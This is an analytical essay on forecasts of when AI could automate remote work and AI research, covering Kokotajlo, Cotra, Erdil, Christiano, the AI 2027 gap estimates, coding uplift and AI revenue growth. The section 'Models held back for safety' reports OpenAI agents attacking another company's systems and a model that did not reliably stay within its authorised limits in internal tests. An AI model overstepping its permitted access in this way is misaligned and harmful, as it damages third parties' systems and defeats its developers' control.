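Revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. Growth seems to have sped up in 2026, though he guessed in February that it would slow somewhat. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July. Tenfold annual growth, the earlier pace, would have brought it to about $38 billion by then. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, gave a similar figure for OpenAI in late September. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

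The company that He and colleagues studied shows how an AI vendor's revenue can grow faster than adoption. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. The Census survey would have counted a firm like this as one user of AI throughout, while Anthropic's income from each of the firm's developers would have grown in line with the spending.

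Revenue is therefore good evidence of what customers will pay, but it only weakly indicates how much more they produce. It still counts against the idea that large organisations can't move quickly, because these companies had almost nothing to sell a few years ago.

Patel uses AI companies' revenue to judge how much ability their models still lack. In December 2025 he wrote that these companies earned about four orders of magnitude less than the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers are paid. That was an exaggeration, because $30 trillion was about 3,000 times what Anthropic alone was earning. If the later reports are right, $30 trillion is now about 220 times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. By Patel's reasoning, models have become much more useful in less than a year but are still a long way from replacing most office workers. The comparison also assumes that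 AI would cost as much as the people it replaced. If competition made AI work cheap, revenue could stay far below wages even after AI was doing much of the work.

### Models held back for safety

In 2026 some models also reached customers late, or not at all, because their developers thought them unsafe. In August, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. In September the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

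If a model exceeds its instructions, the developer may hold it back because it could harm other people, even when it can do the customer's work and the customer is ready to buy it. This reason becomes stronger as the model becomes more capable. Such a model is unreliable in one sense, but neither tinkering nor inherent difficulty explains this kind of delay.

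## How each explanation turns into a date

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil each had to turn a view about tinkering and missing skills into an estimate of the number of years until AI systems *could* do 99% of remote jobs.

### How much training a forecast assumes

Kokotajlo and Cotra both estimated how much computing power it would take to train a good enough model, and then how soon a company could carry out that training. Tinkering lowers the estimate of the computing power needed, because a weaker model is enough. If existing methods are enough, the forecaster also doesn't have to allow time for a new scientific idea.

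Habryka and colleagues record that Cotra expected companies to be spending tens of billions of dollars on a single training run within three or four years. She expected growth to slow after that because the companies would need new chip factories. She gave a 25% chance that AI could replace remote workers by then, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

This expected slowdown means that a modest difference in the training needed can move the date a long way. Suppose the computing power available for one training run grows a hundredfold in the next four years and tenfold every six years after that. A system that needs 100 times today's training is four years away, and one that needs 10,000 times as much is 16 years away. If tinkering cuts the larger requirement to 1,000 times, the wait falls from 16 years to 10. (The growth rates are only an illustration.)

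If models lack a skill that neither engineering nor more training can supply, the forecast has to include the time needed to discover how to supply it. Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think a model based on computing power had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. If the model was wrong in some important way, he expected a much longer wait, because he saw no other clear path to AI that could do most jobs.

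This doubt can move a median by decades. Suppose a computing-power model has a median of 13 years and gives an 85% chance of success within 40 years, but the chance is only 15% if the model is badly wrong. If both cases get equal weight, the overall chance is 50%, so the median becomes 40 years. Erdil's actual forecast also had a very long tail, with a one in three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years and a one in five chance that it would exceed 175.

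Paul Christiano's trust in decomposition and his expectation of slow progress pulled his date in opposite directions. In July 2023, he put the chance of transformative AI by July 2033 at roughly 30%, defining transformative AI as systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. If the yearly chance were constant, his median would be about 19 years away. That fits Cotra's impression that his dates were a little later than hers, although he used a different test and the yearly chance would probably rise over time.

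Losing his bets on self-driving cars had made Christiano more cautious, but not enough to go below 30%. The AI researchers he most respected thought that figure was too low.

### Adding years or multiplying them

Cotra told Kokotajlo that his timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, and Erdil made the same complaint about both their forecasts. Kokotajlo replied that he would correct for the law by adding about three years. Erdil thought forecasters should usually multiply the whole estimate instead, and add a fixed number of years only if they had a special reason to.

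For a short forecast the choice hardly matters. An estimate of 4 years becomes 7 if the forecaster adds three and 8 if she doubles it. An estimate of 13 years becomes 16 or 26. (Erdil didn't name a factor, and the participants' published medians already included some allowance for delay, so this is only an example of the method.)

Kokotajlo added because he thought Hofstadter's law was mostly the *planning fallacy*, people's habit of underestimating how long a plan will take when they imagine its steps one by one. He thought it didn't apply to forecasts that extend a measured trend. He argued that nobody who sees decades of steady improvement in computer chips halves the expected rate just because projects tend to run late.

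He thought the shortest AI forecasts came from imagining steps and the longer ones mostly from trends, so he doubled only the short ones. He could easily picture AI doing remote jobs by 2025, which was two years away, and doubling those two years gave him 2027. He was open to adding a few more years, but found it very implausible that he should add 15.

### Whether a trend in test scores is exempt

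The chip trend is a good guide to future chips because it measures the same thing the forecaster wants to predict. METR's time horizons measure success on tests, but the forecaster wants to predict when a company could do without its engineers. Extending the time-horizon trend may give a good date for a particular score, but someone still has to guess what score would be high enough for a company to do that.

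Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) made this guess in *Timelines Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in which AI comes to do its own research. They wanted to predict when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland thought it would need a time horizon of about six months on real work but about ten years on tasks like METR's, partly because those tasks are tidier than real work and METR times people who are less skilled than the best engineers.

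Ten years is 20 times six months, or about 4.3 doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that horizons doubled every four and a half months, so the difference between tests and real work adds about 19 months to the date. But Lifland's 80% interval for the required test score ran from one month to 1,200 years. At the same doubling rate, models would take more than five years to get from one end of that range to the other. The exemption for trends therefore covers only part of this forecast, and much of the uncertainty is in the rest.

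Kokotajlo's method of adding years is right if real work lags behind tests by a fixed number of years, while Erdil's method is closer if the lag keeps growing. Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on tidier and messier tasks, which supports adding years, but only for work much tidier than most jobs.

In 2025 Erdil raised the related objection that forecasters have to choose which trend to extend, and no test measures how much remote work AI can do. He preferred revenue, which at least reflects what customers will pay for. He estimated that the world spends about $20 trillion a year on work that people could do remotely. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. If it kept growing by the same amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023, it would take centuries. Both forecasts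 extrapolate the same company's revenue, so forecasters still have to judge which kind of growth will continue.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee applied the same caution to robots in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, his discussion with Cotra. She asked whether he would extend a trend in which the production of capable robots doubled every year. He agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is growing, but he didn't think the same was true of repairs or reliability. He said Waymo's software had handled 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier, but it was very hard to predict when it would handle 99.99%.

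### The gaps in *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic also tried to estimate the distance between tests and real engineering directly. Their "benchmarks and gaps" method began with RE-Bench, METR's set of automatically scored AI research tasks. They estimated when a model would match the best people on these tasks, and a simple extrapolation gave 2026. They then listed what such a model might still be unable to do and estimated how many months each gap would take to close.

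The table gives the median estimates in months, assuming AI progress continued at its 2024 pace. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
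| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Compared with Lifland, the FutureSearch forecasters expected AI to handle tidy, month-long projects sooner. Their total time estimate is longer mainly because they allowed much more time for large codebases, vague instructions and unforeseen problems. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that the forecasters roughly agreed on when models would master RE-Bench, so they disagreed mostly about what came afterwards.

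Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data on time horizons and falling costs, but estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. For vague instructions, they looked at how much worse models did on RE-Bench without being able to keep the best of several attempts. Lifland's 80% interval for that gap ran from less than a month to 45 months. The totals are also rough, because estimates with such long upper tails usually add up to more than the sum of their medians.

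One critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* argued that this kind of list has a poor record because people aren't good at judging which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier tests had been more obviously far from real work, although people did once think a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Another commenter pointed out that developers can train models on whatever they can measure. The remaining gaps are therefore mostly things that nobody measures well, and fast progress on tests is weak evidence of how quickly models will close them.

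The "anything else" row in effect allows for Hofstadter's law, and Lifland made a further allowance outside the model. His own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's result of December 2028, because he expected that the model had left something out. In 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

Lifland and his colleagues have since changed their dates in both directions. In May 2025, Lifland's gap-method median moved from 2028 to 2030. Later that year, they reported a coding mistake that had made the median about nine months too early. In the model, AI sped up research more and more on the way to a superhuman coder, and the mistake exaggerated this speedup. In one example, research halfway there should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code gave 3.06.

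AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier methods in December. It forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than they had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up its own development less before then. The estimate of how much AI can help with its own development therefore affected the date about as much as the estimate of how hard that development is.

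### AI that does its own tinkering

Kokotajlo argued in 2023 that AI would automate much of the schlep, first inside AI companies. He was then on a research team at OpenAI, and he thought the team could improve its methods about ten times as fast with AI engineers that worked at ten times human speed. If he was right, the long period of detailed engineering that Christiano expected could become quite short.

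Habryka doubted that more engineers would help so much if companies were short of computing power. Cotra expected a large speed-up eventually, but only after companies had fitted the first AI engineers into their work and improved them. She said a tenfold speed-up "is a lot". If coding takes half of a research project's time, making it ten times as fast speeds up the whole project only 1.8 times, and even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

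Erdil expected AI to help engineers without replacing them. In 2025 he argued that an AI researcher's job is as messy as other remote jobs, and that research also needs experiments, which use scarce computing power. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, AI software would improve ten times faster for at least a few months without a large increase in computing power.

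AI companies' reports for 2026 give Kokotajlo some support. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But people still supervised the work Claude led, and people at OpenAI still chose what to study. Both companies were also judging their own products, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

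The share of work that AI does is hard to convert into a speedup, because the part that people still do may take most of the time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) instead estimated *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. They used uplift to estimate when an *automated coder* will arrive, which they define as AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

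The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now *u*, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, and uplift minus 1 doubles every *D* months, the wait for an automated coder is *D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months, which gives a wait of about 21 months.

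The table keeps his other figures and changes only the present uplift.

| Basis for the present uplift | Uplift | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, lower estimate | 1.04 | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| METR's second trial, higher estimate | 1.2 | 33 months | spring 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's own estimate | 2 | 21 months | spring 2028 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 13 months | autumn 2027 |

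The lowest and highest estimates of how useful AI is today differ enormously, but they lead to dates only two and a half years apart. If growth slows, the dates will be much further apart.

The growth rate rests mainly on reports from Anthropic's employees. Their average estimate rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo thought they probably overestimated the benefit, as the developers in METR's first trial had. He also thought an unusually strong model had made the recent trend look too steep. He chose a slower rate partly because other researchers he respected thought growth was slower.

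A large coding uplift also doesn't speed up all AI research equally. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated that AI made AI research labour overall about 1.7 times as productive, well below the coding uplift Anthropic's staff reported. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

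AI now does some of its own tinkering, and the evidence so far supports Kokotajlo's expectation that AI companies would benefit first. The evidence doesn't yet support a tenfold speed-up.

### Kokotajlo's six stages

Near the end of the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo described six steps to superintelligent AI and asked the others how likely they would consider "AGI by 2027" if each step happened on time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental task people can.

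| Stage | Date in the scenario | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2023 | | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | early 2024 | A better model than GPT-4 can operate a computer from screenshots | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | mid-2024 | Further training turns it into a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | early 2025 | A larger model with a better harness plays some games well at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
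| 4 | mid-2025 | A model keeps improving on customers' tasks, and staff at AI companies are said to be twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | early 2026 | AI does nearly all of its company's research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | mid-2026 | Superintelligent AI exists | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kokotajlo later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment, about a year faster than his median forecast. The early stages came a little late. A reviewer looking back on the dialogue thought the scenario moved somewhat too fast for 2024. Agents that could work alone became widely available in mid-2025, about a year after stage 2. Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4 a few months late.

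Stage 5 has not happened. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026, well short of nearly all of it. The date for stage 6 has passed without superintelligent AI. The scenario accurately described the growing use of AI in coding but was wrong about how soon AI would take over research.

The probabilities also show that the three forecasters disagreed mainly because they started from very different positions. They would have drawn similar lessons from the same events. Between the start and stage 4, Kokotajlo's odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) rose ninefold, Cotra's twelvefold and Erdil's about sevenfold.

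At stage 5, Erdil's odds rose more than fortyfold, while the others' doubled. He took the stage to mean that AI could do almost all the work of running an AI company, which he thought would require general intelligence. If AI automated only the research, he would have raised his forecast only slightly or not at all. So AI that took over AI research would settle his disagreement with Kokotajlo only if it could also do other kinds of work.

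If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, the forecasts are still unresolved. Kokotajlo gave AGI the highest probability, so his forecast will be the furthest off if 2027 ends without it.

### Erdil's median world

Erdil expected that, in a typical future, a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year in ten years, and AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five. He expected AI to help engineers, but to lose track of long chains of reasoning, struggle to speed up complicated code and lack good intuitions about which research to pursue.

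These forecasts were much too slow. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025, and the reported annualised revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI both passed $30 billion in 2026. The reviewer who looked back on the dialogue had assumed that revenue would keep tripling each year, and so expected OpenAI to earn about $30 billion in 2026. That forecast was much better than Erdil's, though still too low if the reports are right. Extending the trend without allowing for delay worked well in this case.

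The weaknesses in research that Erdil attributed to AI still look plausible, given that the original researchers rejected both of the agents' results in the 2026 case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. His broader claim was that AI would be valuable without transforming the economy, and it has not transformed the economy so far. But he expected this to remain true for decades, so three years can't confirm it.

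In early 2025 he said that revenue had grown faster than he expected, and he shortened his median estimate for the full automation of remote jobs from 40 years to 30. He shortened it less than revenue alone would suggest because he thought agents' ability to plan and stay coherent had improved only as fast as he expected. Later that year he put the median at about 20 years, with a 30% chance of full automation within ten.

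### Why Cotra shortened her forecast

After the dialogue, Cotra ran a programme that funded new tests for agents, with tasks that took experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected models to master such tests in two to three years. By the end of 2024, she had shortened her estimate to 1 to 1.5 years. Models could already do self-contained programming tasks that took experts several hours, whereas she had expected them to reliably do only moderately difficult half-hour tasks.

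A reader disputed part of this evidence, pointing out that on one cybersecurity test, models still failed almost every task that had taken the fastest human team more than 40 minutes. Someone replied that those teams were unusually quick and that an ordinary professional might need hours for the same tasks.

Cotra shortened her forecast more than she would have for test scores alone, because friends who programmed were getting useful results from agents on jobs that would have taken the friends up to an hour. She took this as a sign that progress on tests was reaching real work after a moderate delay, though she called this evidence noisier.

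Her expectations for everyone else were again too high. She had expected an agent that could book flights, reserve restaurants and shop well enough for her to use it before models could do hour-long coding tasks, but the coding ability came first. She wrote that her dates would have matched Kokotajlo's if she had seen both useful assistants and the rapid progress on tests. Kokotajlo was less troubled by the lack of useful assistants, because he had expected widely useful ones to arrive only a year or two before superintelligence.

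### Forecasts in 2026

Cotra, who now works at METR, recently said she thinks *self-sufficient AI* will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Such AI would run its own mines, factories and power stations and keep expanding if every human died, which is a much harder test than remote work. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. His main reasons are that cheap, durable robots take a long time to develop and that much of what factory workers know isn't written down.

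In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August update moved the project's dates slightly earlier. It compared three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three, and Lifland and colleagues admit that their existing views may have influenced their choices.

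They also compared events with the scenario in *AI 2027* and estimate that progress has been about 70–90% as fast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when he and his co-authors began writing it, as Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so they leave out pauses like OpenAI's in 2026. An automated coder would not be able to do every remote job. Kokotajlo puts the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

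Some forecasters have moved their dates earlier again after a METR report from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks many of them were reacting late to what AI companies had already said. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

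Christiano has changed his emphasis the most. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says AI will probably improve much faster within a year or two, as it begins to automate AI research. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. In 2023 he gave such systems only about a 30% chance of arriving within ten years. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, also thinks developers should probably slow down.

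Larger groups of forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting other events.

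The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could replace all of Anthropic's programmers and still not count as AGI because it handled supplier contracts worse than a good lawyer.
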